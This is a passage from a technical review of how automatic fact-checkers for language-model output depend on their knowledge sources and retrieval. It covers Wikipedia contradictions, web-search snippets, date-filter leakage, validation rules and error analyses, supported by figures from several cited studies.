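D-FActScore checks each group of facts against a single page, so it can again reject correct facts that are recorded on other pages. Chiang and Lee attribute the gap between the two scores to a model's tendency to mix people up, which is convincing for Llama. But ChatGPT kept people apart almost perfectly and still lost 6.2 points, so some of its gap may come from correct facts that were missing from the chosen page. The size of these gaps is also weak evidence about ordinary biographies, since every name in the test was ambiguous.

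Shared names can cause false rejection too. Wikipedia's article on the gunmaker John Browning mentions his half-brother Jonathan, born in 1859. Their father, born in 1805, was also named Jonathan Browning. A verifier that retrieved the father's page would seem to have good reason to reject the correct claim that Jonathan Browning was born in 1859. Semnani and colleagues, who discuss this case, found that every automatic system they tested often confused people or things with the same name.

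### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Min and colleagues' formula assumes that the knowledge source does not contradict itself. Semnani and colleagues measured how often English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 atomic facts at random from its articles and gave each to CLAIRE, a system in which a language model repeatedly searches the encyclopaedia for passages that conflict with the fact. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and human reviewers confirmed 23 as contradictions. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%.

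This is a minimum, because the reviewers looked only at what CLAIRE flagged, and CLAIRE may have missed some conflicts. It also measures conflicts rather than false statements. When two statements really conflict, at least one must be wrong, but the method does not establish which.

The researchers also built a larger collection of 331 contradictions from Wikipedia's more important articles. More than half involved numbers, and 23% of the total involved numbers that differed by one, often dates. In one case, the article on Oscar Niemeyer gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's own article gives a birth date that would make him 34. The guidelines did not count every mismatch as a contradiction. For example, one article converts New York's 5-cent subway fare of 1904 to $2 in 2023 money and another to $1.70, which the researchers put down to possible rounding.

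When Wikipedia contradicts itself, a verifier's verdict can depend on which passage the retriever finds. Semnani and colleagues looked at FEVEROUS, a set of claims that people had labelled using evidence from Wikipedia. Of the claims labelled as supported, 7.3% conflicted with something elsewhere in the encyclopaedia, so an annotator who found the other passage could have labelled them as refuted. One such claim concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who received a French title in 1515. A table on another page wrongly dates the title's creation 23 years earlier, to the year he was born.

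A verifier that reads only the subject's page avoids contradictions between articles, but not those within one. In the article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer, the text gives 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table gives 2008. In another article, a table shows that the film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala one award for a debut director, but a sentence in the text refers to several. Min and colleagues checked the news story cited for that sentence and found that it did not support the claim. A verifier that retrieved the sentence without the table would accept the false claim that he won several such awards for the film, with Wikipedia as evidence.

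A contradiction rate of about 3% in Wikipedia hardly matters when Wikipedia fails to support 40% of a model's claims, but if the model's real error rate is 1% or 2%, the contradictions could affect as many verdicts as the model's mistakes. A verifier can't easily set the disputed facts aside, either. When Semnani and colleagues gave CLAIRE one contradicted fact and one consistent fact from their test set, it gave the contradicted one the higher suspicion score only 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

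A statement may be hard to trace to a source even if nothing in Wikipedia contradicts it. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined 1,485 biographies, including those of everyone in the FActScore data. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare claims in the body of each article with their cited sources, and about 27% lacked support in the sources the model could read. About 20% of claims in the opening sections had no support in the rest of the article, and these were often about dates and places of birth and death.

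These figures do not mean that a quarter of Wikipedia is wrong. Many articles cite books or paywalled newspapers, which the study could not check, and editors often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled a pilot set of 160 claims. But the results show how much FActScore's standard depends on trust in Wikipedia. A verdict of "supported" means that a Wikipedia editor wrote something equivalent to the claim, and a reader with only a web browser could not trace many of these claims beyond Wikipedia.

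### Claims newer than the copy

A frozen copy also becomes less accurate as the world changes. Suppose a footballer moved from Brann to Rosenborg in 2024. A verifier using a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023 would reject the true claim that she plays for Rosenborg and accept the outdated claim that she plays for Brann. Neither verdict counts as a verifier error, because both agree with the knowledge source. But a model with up-to-date training data that names Rosenborg would score lower than an older model that names Brann.

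This makes an old copy unsuitable for comparing models trained in different years, at least on living people. The copy's age has little effect on checking claims about people who died long ago. It also matters less when a model writes from the same copy that the verifier uses. Chiang and Lee gave their models passages from December 2018, so the models were unlikely to mention anything later.

Choosing subjects from the past only partly solves the problem. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared models on biographies of people who led their countries in 2015, partly to ensure there was enough material about them online. But a biography of a 2015 president can also describe an election or a trial in 2025.

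A newer copy would cover recent events, but older scores would no longer be comparable unless someone reran the verifier on all the old texts. The human labels would also need rechecking. A newer copy may also lack information that was in the old one, because editors sometimes delete it. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025), which compares dated versions of the same Wikipedia pages, accounts for this with a test condition that combines all versions of a page up to a certain year. This preserves the deleted material, but it would also put the footballer's old and new clubs side by side, and the judging model would have to work out which was current.

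A verifier that searches the live web can also use a cutoff date, but it has to check each page against that date. *OpenFC* discards anything published after its cutoff and any page whose publication date it cannot determine, so it loses some usable evidence that a complete copy from the cutoff date would have kept.

### Other language editions

Fact-checkers usually use English Wikipedia, even when the text or its subject has nothing to do with English. Shafayat and colleagues used a version of FActScore built on open models to test two ways of scoring biographies in other languages.

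The simpler way is to translate the biography into English and check it against English Wikipedia. To see whether translation distorts the score, the researchers took biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled, translated them into eight languages, then translated them back into English and checked them. The average scores stayed within about four points of the annotators' scores in every language, including Swahili and Bengali. Scores for individual biographies were less reliable, and their errors had a standard deviation of 13 or 14 points.

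Many local politicians and other regional figures have no article in the English Wikipedia, which is a bigger obstacle than translation. To check claims about them, a verifier would need an edition in another language.

Shafayat and colleagues tested this by replacing the English articles with translated articles from each of the eight other editions. They used up to 157 people from the FActScore data, depending on how many each edition covered. The errors were smallest with the French, Spanish and German editions and larger with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. Article length seems to explain much of the difference, since the error fell steadily as the articles became longer. The pattern held in a second test on people with long articles in their regional language.

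Combining the articles from the Asian-language editions reduced the error to about 20 points, close to the error for the French, Spanish or German edition alone. Combining the European editions, or all eight, brought it close to zero.

However, these errors measure disagreement with English Wikipedia rather than with the facts. Human annotators labeled the claims using the English edition, and the second test used the automatic score from English articles as its benchmark. If a Korean article contained a true detail that the English one lacked, accepting a claim about that detail would count as a mistake. The results therefore show that short articles are poor substitutes for long English ones, but not whether the Korean edition would be the better source for a Korean politician, the case where someone would most want to use it.

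The same dependence on English affects comparisons between regions. Shafayat and colleagues found that models wrote more accurately about leaders from North America and Europe than about leaders from elsewhere, whatever the language of the biography. Models probably know more about those leaders, but if English Wikipedia also has fuller articles on them, some of the difference comes from the knowledge source, and the scores alone don't show how much. Combining language editions would not help with someone whose only article, in any language, is a few lines long.

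## Live web search as the knowledge source

A search engine covers local newspapers, company sites and film databases, so a verifier that uses one can check claims about people whose Wikipedia article is short or doesn't exist. But the judging model usually receives only snippets, the line or two of text that Google shows under each link. These vary with the wording of the query and the day of the search, so there is no fixed text that anyone can reread.

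### How SAFE and VeriScore search

Once SAFE has rewritten a claim and checked its relevance, it starts a search loop, which Zhao and colleagues describe:

1. The model writes a search query, and the system sends it to Google.
2. The system keeps the snippets of the top three results, without the page titles.
3. Steps 1 and 2 repeat until the system has made five searches.
4. The model reads all the snippets, up to 15 of them, and decides whether they support the claim.

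Repeating the search lets a later query fill a gap left by an earlier one. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses a verifier built on SAFE's design, and its model has access to its previous queries and their results before it writes the next one.

The extra searches often return the same pages. Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE on the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. At least three of SAFE's five searches returned the same snippet from a film database, which gave the film's total of 50 nominations for all awards just before the words "Academy Awards, USA". SAFE concluded that the film had 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. SAFE also rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page describes his stage career over several paragraphs, but the snippets only called him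 an actor, comedian and theatre director and listed some of his films.

VeriScore searches once per claim, using the claim as the query, and its judging model reads the list of up to ten results. Like SAFE, it doesn't open the pages, though some later systems do.

Searching only once per claim saves a lot of time. Zhao and colleagues' biographies contained 44 claims on average, so SAFE needed up to 220 Google searches per biography. It took almost 29 minutes and cost 49 cents for each one. Song and colleagues report that VeriScore's open judging model can check about 10,000 claims in two hours, not counting the time to extract them.

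### When a search finds nothing

People can judge claims from web search results fairly consistently. Song and colleagues had three annotators check 320 claims, using a single search for each. The claims came from model answers to eight kinds of prompt, including biographies, history questions and continuations of recent books. The annotators marked whether each search result supported or contradicted the claim, then labelled the claim as a whole. All three labelled the same 50 claims and divided up the rest. They agreed unanimously on 82% of the shared claims, with a kappa of 0.73 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

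The search results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for about 42%. The first result was useful, meaning that it supported or contradicted the claim, 35.6% of the time. Each of the next four was useful more than 30% of the time, and the sixth to ninth between 27% and 29%. The tenth was useful only 13.3% of the time.

A verifier that read only the first result would therefore have no usable evidence for nearly two thirds of claims. *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) varied the number of snippets per query on 100 claims. More snippets kept adding relevant evidence, but the verdicts were best at ten snippets and became worse after that as irrelevant text built up.

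Because VeriScore merges inconclusive claims with contradicted ones, a failed search lowers the score as much as a false claim does. This affects some kinds of writing more than others. Song and colleagues examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's explanations and book continuations, half of which VeriScore had marked as unsupported. The supported claims resembled sentences from an encyclopaedia. The unsupported ones often linked two facts or summed up a large subject, such as the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a changing world. No search snippet directly contradicted these claims, but none fully covered them. Claims from explanations were also longer, averaging 12 words compared with 7 for claims from biographies.

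Suppose that 5% of the claims in a biography are false, and so are 5% of the claims in an essay on medieval trade. The search finds support for 90% of the true claims in the biography but only 60% of those in the essay. Even if the verifier never accepts a false claim, the unsupported shares will be:

- biography: 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%
- essay: 1 − (0.95 × 0.60) = 43%

The essay looks three times as inaccurate as the biography, although both are equally accurate.

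Published results for SAFE may partly reflect this problem. Zhuang reports that SAFE was 63%, 47% and 55% accurate on three sets of claims, mostly from chatbot answers. A program that accepted every claim without searching would have scored 76%, 71% and 70%. SAFE has no separate label for a failed search, so true claims for which it finds no evidence count against it. Some of the errors probably also come from the judging model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is old and weak. FIRE, another verifier that uses Google, did better with GPT-4o, but its 64% on the second set was still below the 71% from accepting every claim.

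Reporting contradicted and inconclusive claims separately would take little extra work. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave its most balanced verdicts when it could choose among all three labels, and they merged the labels afterwards. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of how well models search the web, further separates pages that don't support a claim from pages that the evaluator couldn't reach because of a timeout, a network fault or a block on automated visitors.

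Text extraction from web pages can fail often. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams built systems to check real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, the organisers supplied web pages collected through Google. One team found that for 297 of 500 claims, text extraction had failed on at least one of the pages that the human annotators had used as evidence.

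### Google and Wikipedia on the same text

On the 786 biography claims, FActScore agreed with Zhao and colleagues' annotators 70% of the time and SAFE agreed 84.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' own verifier, BAFE, reached 89.3%. It checks the Wikipedia page first and searches Google only if the page doesn't support the claim. It makes a single search and reads the titles and snippets of five results.

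BAFE's lead over SAFE suggests that a whole article is often better evidence than scattered snippets when the article covers the fact. However, giving every claim two chances to pass makes it more likely that a false claim will be marked as supported. This matters little in biographies where most claims are true, but could matter more in a text with many errors.

This test can't show whether Google is a better source than Wikipedia as a whole, because FActScore uses only one Wikipedia page. Huang and Chen made a closer comparison while training language models to make fewer factual errors. To save money, they replaced SAFE's Google search with a retriever that searched a December 2021 copy of all of Wikipedia. They used the top three passages for each query and allowed at most two searches per claim.

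In preliminary experiments, they found that this version's claim counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for not-supported claims. They concluded that the change had very little effect on the results.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because longer answers contain more claims of both kinds. For example, two verifiers might check five answers with 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 claims. If one accepts 80% of the claims in each answer and the other independently accepts 60%, their counts of supported and not-supported claims will each have a correlation of 1. But the second verifier will reject twice as many claims as the first, and the two will agree on only 56% of individual claims, as expected by chance.

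Huang and Chen's figures could therefore come from two verifiers with quite different rates of false support and false rejection. Even without the effect of length, a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in the not-supported counts unexplained (1 − 0.82² = 0.33), and people use these counts to measure hallucination. The two verifiers also follow the same steps apart from the search. If both judging models misread a sentence in the same way, the mistake would raise the correlation.

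To show that the sources are interchangeable, someone would have to run both versions on the same claims, collect human labels, and compare the two kinds of error separately. The correlations do support the weaker conclusion that a cheap Wikipedia search roughly predicts which answers SAFE would rate well on the broad factual topics that Huang and Chen used.

### Unreliable, outdated and copied pages

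Wikipedia articles go through some editing, but a web search can return a government agency's page next to an anonymous forum post. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need from automated tools, argues that these tools must weigh the reliability of their evidence as fact-checkers do. It also notes that current systems tend to rely on secondary sources such as news articles and Wikipedia.

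VeriScore's definitions do not distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. One inaccurate web page can make a false claim count as supported if the other results don't mention the matter. An inaccurate page that contradicts a true claim can also stop it from counting as supported, however good the other nine results are.

The measured effect of source quality is fairly small. Zhuang's verifier has the model choose credible sites before it searches, and without this step its average accuracy over five sets of claims fell from 76.0% to 74.4%. The largest drop was on scientific claims, from 85.9% to 82.2%, but that set had only 191 claims, so the difference is about seven verdicts. The test measures the effect of this particular filter, so if the model picks sites badly, the result understates how much source quality matters.

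Good pages can also mislead when they cover a different date from the claim. Zhuang cites a claim from 2023 that the United States had 94 operating nuclear reactors. The official figure for 2023 was 93, but by 2024 it was 94. A verifier that searched in 2024 without specifying the year would probably find an official page that seemed to support the claim.

Machine-written pages could be a more serious problem, because they may contain the same mistakes as the text being checked. For example, a chatbot might invent a prize for a little-known novelist, and someone might post the answer online. A verifier that later checks another answer with the same invention may find the post and accept it as evidence. VeriScore might be especially likely to find it, because it uses the claim itself as the search query. The same thing can happen with human writing if a verifier checks a published article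 and finds sites that have copied it, even though the copies add no evidence beyond the original.

It's hard to say how often this happens, because the agreement figures from Zhao and colleagues and from Song and colleagues do not separate machine-written or copied pages from the rest. A copy of Wikipedia avoids the problem if it predates the text under test. A verifier that uses the live web could exclude every page published after the text, but search engines do this unreliably.

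### Pages that disagree

Song and colleagues found some search results supporting and others contradicting the same part of a claim in only 7 of 320 cases (2.2%). Most claims in a model's answer concern matters few people dispute, and many searches returned too little evidence for a conflict to appear.

Claims that fact-checkers choose to investigate are more contentious. In the AVeriTeC contest, annotators labeled about 5% of the test claims "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". A typical example is the claim that the United States had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007 but rose again in 2018.

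The contest counted a claim as correct only if the system gave the right verdict and retrieved evidence close enough to the annotators' own. By this measure, systems got an average of 36% of supported claims and 32% of refuted claims right, but only 6% of claims with conflicting evidence. The winning team got 73% of refuted claims and 19% of conflicting ones right. Some teams chose to ignore the rarer labels, and one blocked its model from using them because the model predicted them too often. The 6% average is therefore partly due to how teams pursued a high overall score.

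People also reviewed a sample of the evidence that the systems had found. When the reviewers judged the evidence to be conflicting, the systems had answered "refuted" 54% of the time and "conflicting" only 36% of the time. The sample was small, but the result suggests that these systems tend to reject a claim when sources disagree instead of reporting the disagreement.

### Pages that give away the answer

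An article by a professional fact-checker is excellent evidence for someone who wants to know whether a claim is true. But when researchers test a verifier on claims that fact-checkers have already investigated, the verifier can copy the published verdict, so its score doesn't show how well it would do on a new claim.

In the AVeriTeC contest, a mistake with date formats let later pages, including fact-check articles, into the evidence for some of the last 1,215 test claims. The average score was 30% on those 1,215 claims and 27% on the 1,000 unaffected claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues noted that one team using Google instead of the supplied pages had also improved, and they doubted that the mistake had greatly affected any group of teams.

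The published scores suggest it had a small effect. The three teams that used Google averaged 36% on both parts, while the other entries rose from 26% to 29%. But three teams is a small sample, and the later claims may have been easier for other reasons.

Researchers can try to block such articles. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any snippet containing words such as "fact-check" or "debunk". With these restrictions, the search found no evidence for 667 claims. Such a filter can also remove useful pages that happen to mention a fact-check.

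The other common method is to limit the search to pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested it on 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They set Google's date filter to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A third of the pages contained information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong hint about the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page revealed it outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

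They identified several reasons why a page can contain information newer than its date. Site owners update old pages, as with a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar that linked to news from December 2023. Some pages carry the wrong date, such as one marked as last updated in 2020 that mentions Finland joining NATO in 2023. Pages with wrong dates would also get past *OpenFC*'s check of publication dates.

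Pages that leaked the answer made a model's forecasts much more accurate. El Lahib and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On questions where some page revealed the answer, the model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked strongly.

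The percentages are approximate because a model detected the leaks, and it matched human ratings on 76% of 134 sampled pages. A verifier also reads far fewer than 100 pages. In the forecasting experiment, about five pages per question leaked strongly. If those pages were spread evenly through the results, a set of ten would include at least one about 40% of the time.

Later information that gets past a date filter could inflate the scores of any verifier tested on old claims. Zhuang, for example, relied on a date limit to keep fact-check articles out of the AVeriTeC test. Later information can also make a verifier wrongly reject a claim that was true on the date in question but has since become outdated.

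### Results that change between searches

Search results change quickly, but overall accuracy seems to change much less. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had a model judge answers to 2,000 questions from each of two question sets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, using the top three search results, then repeated the searches about three months later. The average overlap between the old and new results was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA. Overlap here is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number of different pages on either, so two lists of three that share two pages score 0.5. A stricter measure that also considered the order of the results gave 0.30 and 0.24.

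Despite this, the error rate among verdicts the system accepted changed by at most about one percentage point. (The system could decline to judge when the model was unsure.) Zhuang similarly reports that accuracy on claims changed by less than half a point between tests run two months apart. This makes sense for well-documented facts, because one good page can replace another.

However, a stable error rate can hide changes in individual verdicts if they cancel out, and the number of changed verdicts isn't reported for either test. Badshah and colleagues repeated only the verdicts that used search results and kept those the model had given from memory, which makes the system look steadier. Most of the questions or claims in both tests were already at least a year old, and pages about current events probably change more.

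Sometimes a fact changes before the verifier retrieves the page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked the AI summaries above Google's search results against the pages they cite. Some of these pages gave live information, such as the weather, school closures or whether an app was working. By the time the researchers collected such a page, it could contradict a summary that had been correct. They excluded the cases they could identify by keyword, including 248 claims about jobs and education, technology and shopping.

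Researchers usually make a test repeatable by saving the search results. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of scientific safety risks, stores the full response to every query and publishes the collection so that anyone can rerun the evaluation on the same evidence. It also filters by date to exclude later pages, though El Lahib and colleagues' results suggest that some will get through.

Saved search results work best with a verifier like VeriScore, because the same claim always produces the same query. SAFE's model writes its own queries, and if the wording changes slightly, the saved results no longer match and the system has to search the live web again.

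## Whether the right evidence reaches the judging model

A verifier can reach a wrong verdict because it never found the evidence or because the judging model misjudged the evidence it found. More searching can only fix the first problem. Min and colleagues sorted 30 mistakes made by FActScore's ChatGPT verifier to see which problem was more common.

| Cause of the mistake | Share of 30 |
|---|---|
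| The five passages had no direct evidence for or against the claim | 70% |
| Other passages distracted the model from the right one | 17% |
| The claim made no sense without its context | 7% |
| The model misread the right passage | 3% |
| The human label was wrong | 3% |

In the distraction cases, ChatGPT reached the right verdict when given only the correct passage. The necessary evidence was therefore retrieved in six of the 30 mistakes and missing in 21, or 70%. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for that percentage runs from about 51% to 85%.

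The retriever probably didn't cause all 21 errors. Min and colleagues tried three retrievers with their LLaMA verifier, and the F1 scores differed by less than a point. Some claims, like the one about Julia Faye's film role, also need to be checked against the whole page. And since most of the LLaMA verifier's mistakes are claims it wrongly marked as supported, it must sometimes have guessed that a claim was true when Wikipedia had nothing on it to retrieve. The judging model therefore probably caused part of the 70%.

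### Following the evidence from source to verdict

A more exact method starts with claims for which people have already recorded the evidence, and checks where that evidence goes missing. Suppose one sentence settles whether Ragna Vestli joined the orchestra in 1958, and the verifier gets the claim wrong. There are four possibilities:

1. The sentence isn't in the knowledge source, so the verifier needs a better source.
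2. The source contains the sentence, but the search doesn't return it. A different query or retriever might.
3. The search returns the sentence, but the verifier ranks it too low to include it in the evidence packet.
4. The sentence is in the packet and the verdict is still wrong, so another search for it would be pointless.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed 293 claims through these stages. They took 100 from FEVER, a set of short statements based on Wikipedia; 93 from FEVER 2.0, which contains claims written to mislead verifiers; and 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC. The judging model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, which is small by current standards. Each search combined keyword matching with matching by meaning and returned up to 40 passages. A second model ranked them, and at most eight went into the packet.

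The researchers checked every claim against a small source and a full one. The small source contained only evidence that annotators had recorded: about 50 passages for each of the two Wikipedia sets, and the annotators' questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. The full source was a copy of Wikipedia with 20.8 million passages or, for AVeriTeC, a collection of archived web pages for each claim. A search of the small source is very unlikely to miss the right evidence, so nearly all the errors made with that source must come from a later stage.

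Of the 293 claims, 228 had evidence, and the other 65 are Wikipedia claims that annotators labelled "not enough information". With the small source, a single search put the complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims, but the verifier still got 62 of the 228 wrong. The table shows where the evidence went missing for these errors and for the 90 errors with the full source.

| Stage | Small source | Full source |
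|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the source | 0 | 37 |
| In the source but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| In the packet, but wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| No valid result from the system | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

Accuracy over all 293 claims also fell with the full source, from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC.

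Retrieval may not have caused the whole drop, because the full source also replaced the annotators' tidy answers with raw web text, which is harder to use even when the search finds it. All 37 errors in the first row are AVeriTeC claims for which the archive lacked at least one page that the annotators had cited. On the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the archive, correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13. "In the packet" is also a weaker standard here, because the researchers counted any passage from a cited page, even if it wasn't the relevant one.

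On the two Wikipedia sets, the verifier made 27 errors on claims with recorded evidence, whether it used the small source or the full Wikipedia. Nearly all the accuracy lost with the full Wikipedia came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information". The verifier got 49 of them right with the small source but only 14 with the full one. For 39 of these claims, the small source had nothing on the subject, so it was easy to abstain. The full Wikipedia supplied related passages, and the model usually answered "supported" or "refuted" based on them.

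Some of those answers are probably false support. Others may be correct, based on evidence the annotators missed, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check them. A verifier with only two labels would also do better on these claims, because a mistaken "refuted" would count as a correct "not supported".

Missing evidence doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. On FEVER, keyword search alone delivered the complete evidence for 43 of 66 claims, compared with 54 for the combined search, yet accuracy was slightly higher with keyword search (66% against 62%). Another passage may have been good enough, or the model may have known the answer from its training. The table therefore shows where the recorded evidence was lost, but that loss may not have caused the error.

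### Retrieval errors in larger and smaller sources

Two other studies of fact-checking errors found different main causes, and the size of the source searched probably explains much of the difference. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model that searched all of English Wikipedia. They labelled 250 of its errors by hand, and retrieval failures were the largest group. In most of these failures, the system had retrieved a page about someone or something else with a similar name.

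These were also the errors on which the system was most confident. If a passage about the wrong Jonathan Browning clearly gives a date of birth, nothing in the packet looks doubtful. The system was least confident when the evidence was thin or ambiguous. A low confidence score can therefore help users spot missing evidence, but it is less help in spotting evidence about the wrong person.

Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, used a much smaller source, a single research paper. They took 500 claims directly from papers, so every claim was supported, and asked five models to check each one against passages from its paper. Then they examined 150 errors, 30 from each model:

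- In 83 (55%), the model had the right passage but was too strict. It refused to accept the claim because the passage did not repeat some detail, such as an exact count.
- In 54 (36%), the supporting passage was not in the packet.
- In 13 (9%), the reply was too badly formatted to contain a usable verdict.

All the claims in this test were supported, so these shares measure only how often the model wrongly rejected a claim. They also show that retrieval can fail even within one document. Giving the model the whole paper was not clearly better than giving it retrieved passages. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 87% of the claims with the whole paper and 82% to 90% with only retrieved passages, depending on the retriever.

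### Correct verdicts that the verifier overruled

In Pavlíček and colleagues' test with the small source, the fact-checker returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The packet contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. For 15 of the 33, the judging model itself had returned "not enough information". For the other 18, it had given a different verdict, which the surrounding program replaced with "not enough information".

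The program applies four validation rules, which are meant to stop the verifier from giving a verdict it can't justify:

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the model itself rated as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of "supported" also needs the model to report that the evidence covers the whole claim.
- If the model rates passages as pointing in opposite directions, its verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
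- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

Any verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information".

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence describing the holiday as honouring those contributions. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, and it rated the passage as refuting, but it entered "supported" as its final verdict. The program found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". The final answer was wrong even though the search had found the right evidence and the model had interpreted it correctly.

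Five of the 18 replaced verdicts followed this pattern. The rule correctly detected a contradiction but could only abstain. If the program had taken the verdict from the model's ratings of the passages, it would have got all five right.

Over all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts:

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
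| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage of the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicting passages | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Reporting words | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The check on reporting words caused most of the drop in accuracy, partly because a simple word list triggers it. It blocked a correct refutation of a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the claim contained "declared". A claim that 35% of revenue goes to states also triggered it, because the program mistook "states" for a verb. On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced accuracy from 71% to 65%, slightly below the 66% that a program would have scored by answering "refuted" every time.

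The same rules would perform much better in a verifier with two labels. They removed ten correct verdicts, but the researchers' list of individual claims shows that eight of these were refutations, which would count as "not supported" before and after the change. The other two would become false rejections, and the five cases like Labor Day would change from false support to correct verdicts. Rules of this kind are therefore mainly a problem for systems that report "refuted" separately, or whose users need to know that a claim is false and not merely unproven.

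In the 15 cases where the model itself declined to decide, it seems to have required more explicit evidence than the annotators did. For example, it did not reject the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film when the passage called it science fiction. In four AVeriTeC cases, it did not accept a story's origin on a satirical or fabricated news site as proof that the story was false. Claude, Anthropic's model, proposed these explanations from the saved replies, and nobody has independently checked them.

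To see whether other models behaved the same way, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence packets for all 293 claims. Three were Qwen models with 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters, and the rest came from other developers and had between 14 and 32 billion. Of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, each model answered "not enough information" on between 17 and 82. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did so least often, so greater size did not make a model more decisive. On 26 claims, at least seven of the ten models abstained.

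Across all ten models, the models themselves produced 391 of these 476 abstentions, and the validation rules produced the other 85. The rules lowered accuracy for seven models, raised it for two and made no difference to one. The effects ranged from 15 fewer correct verdicts to four more. Eight of the ten models sometimes contradicted their own passage ratings, as in the Labor Day case. This comparison used an earlier prompt and left out the check on reporting words. The researchers did not trace the evidence in these packets, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

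### Whether searching again helps

A second search can find evidence that a verifier couldn't have known to look for in the first. Pavlíček and colleagues give the invented example of a claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. To check it, a verifier may need one passage saying that Mira founded Acme, another saying that she was born in Alder, and a third saying that Alder is in France. The verifier can't include Alder in its first query because the claim doesn't mention it.

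They compared a single search with several methods that can search again. In the simplest, the model decides whether the packet is sufficient and, if not, writes another query, for up to three rounds. In another, the model plans up to three questions before it searches, then follows up on any that remain unanswered. The most flexible is an agent that chooses its own search methods, opens passages and decides when to stop, with a limit of six searches and twelve model calls. The table shows their accuracy with the full source.

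| Method | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | about 1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Same single search, run again | about 1 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Search again if needed | 2.3–2.7 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Planned questions | about 4.6 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Agent | 7.7–10.9 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

On both Wikipedia sets, the agent scored the same as a second run of the single search. On AVeriTeC, its six-point lead over the first run has a 95% interval from −3 to +15. The agent searched for longer, but its packets contained the complete evidence for fewer claims, 43 on FEVER and 42 on FEVER 2.0, compared with 54 and 55 for the single search. It sometimes found the right passages but left them out of the packet.

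Another method, in which the model had to answer each question before asking the next, made results clearly worse. In the small-source test it lost 14 to 23 points, partly because the model often failed to produce the structured replies the method needed, and the researchers counted those failures as errors.

The second row of the table matters for any comparison of verifiers because the model sometimes changed its verdict when it received an identical request. The researchers had set the model's randomness to zero and fixed its random seed, which should make its answers repeatable. When they repeated the single search with the small source, the requests for all 293 claims were identical, but the model changed its verdict on 20 of them. With the full source, all but one of the requests were identical, and the model changed 32 verdicts.

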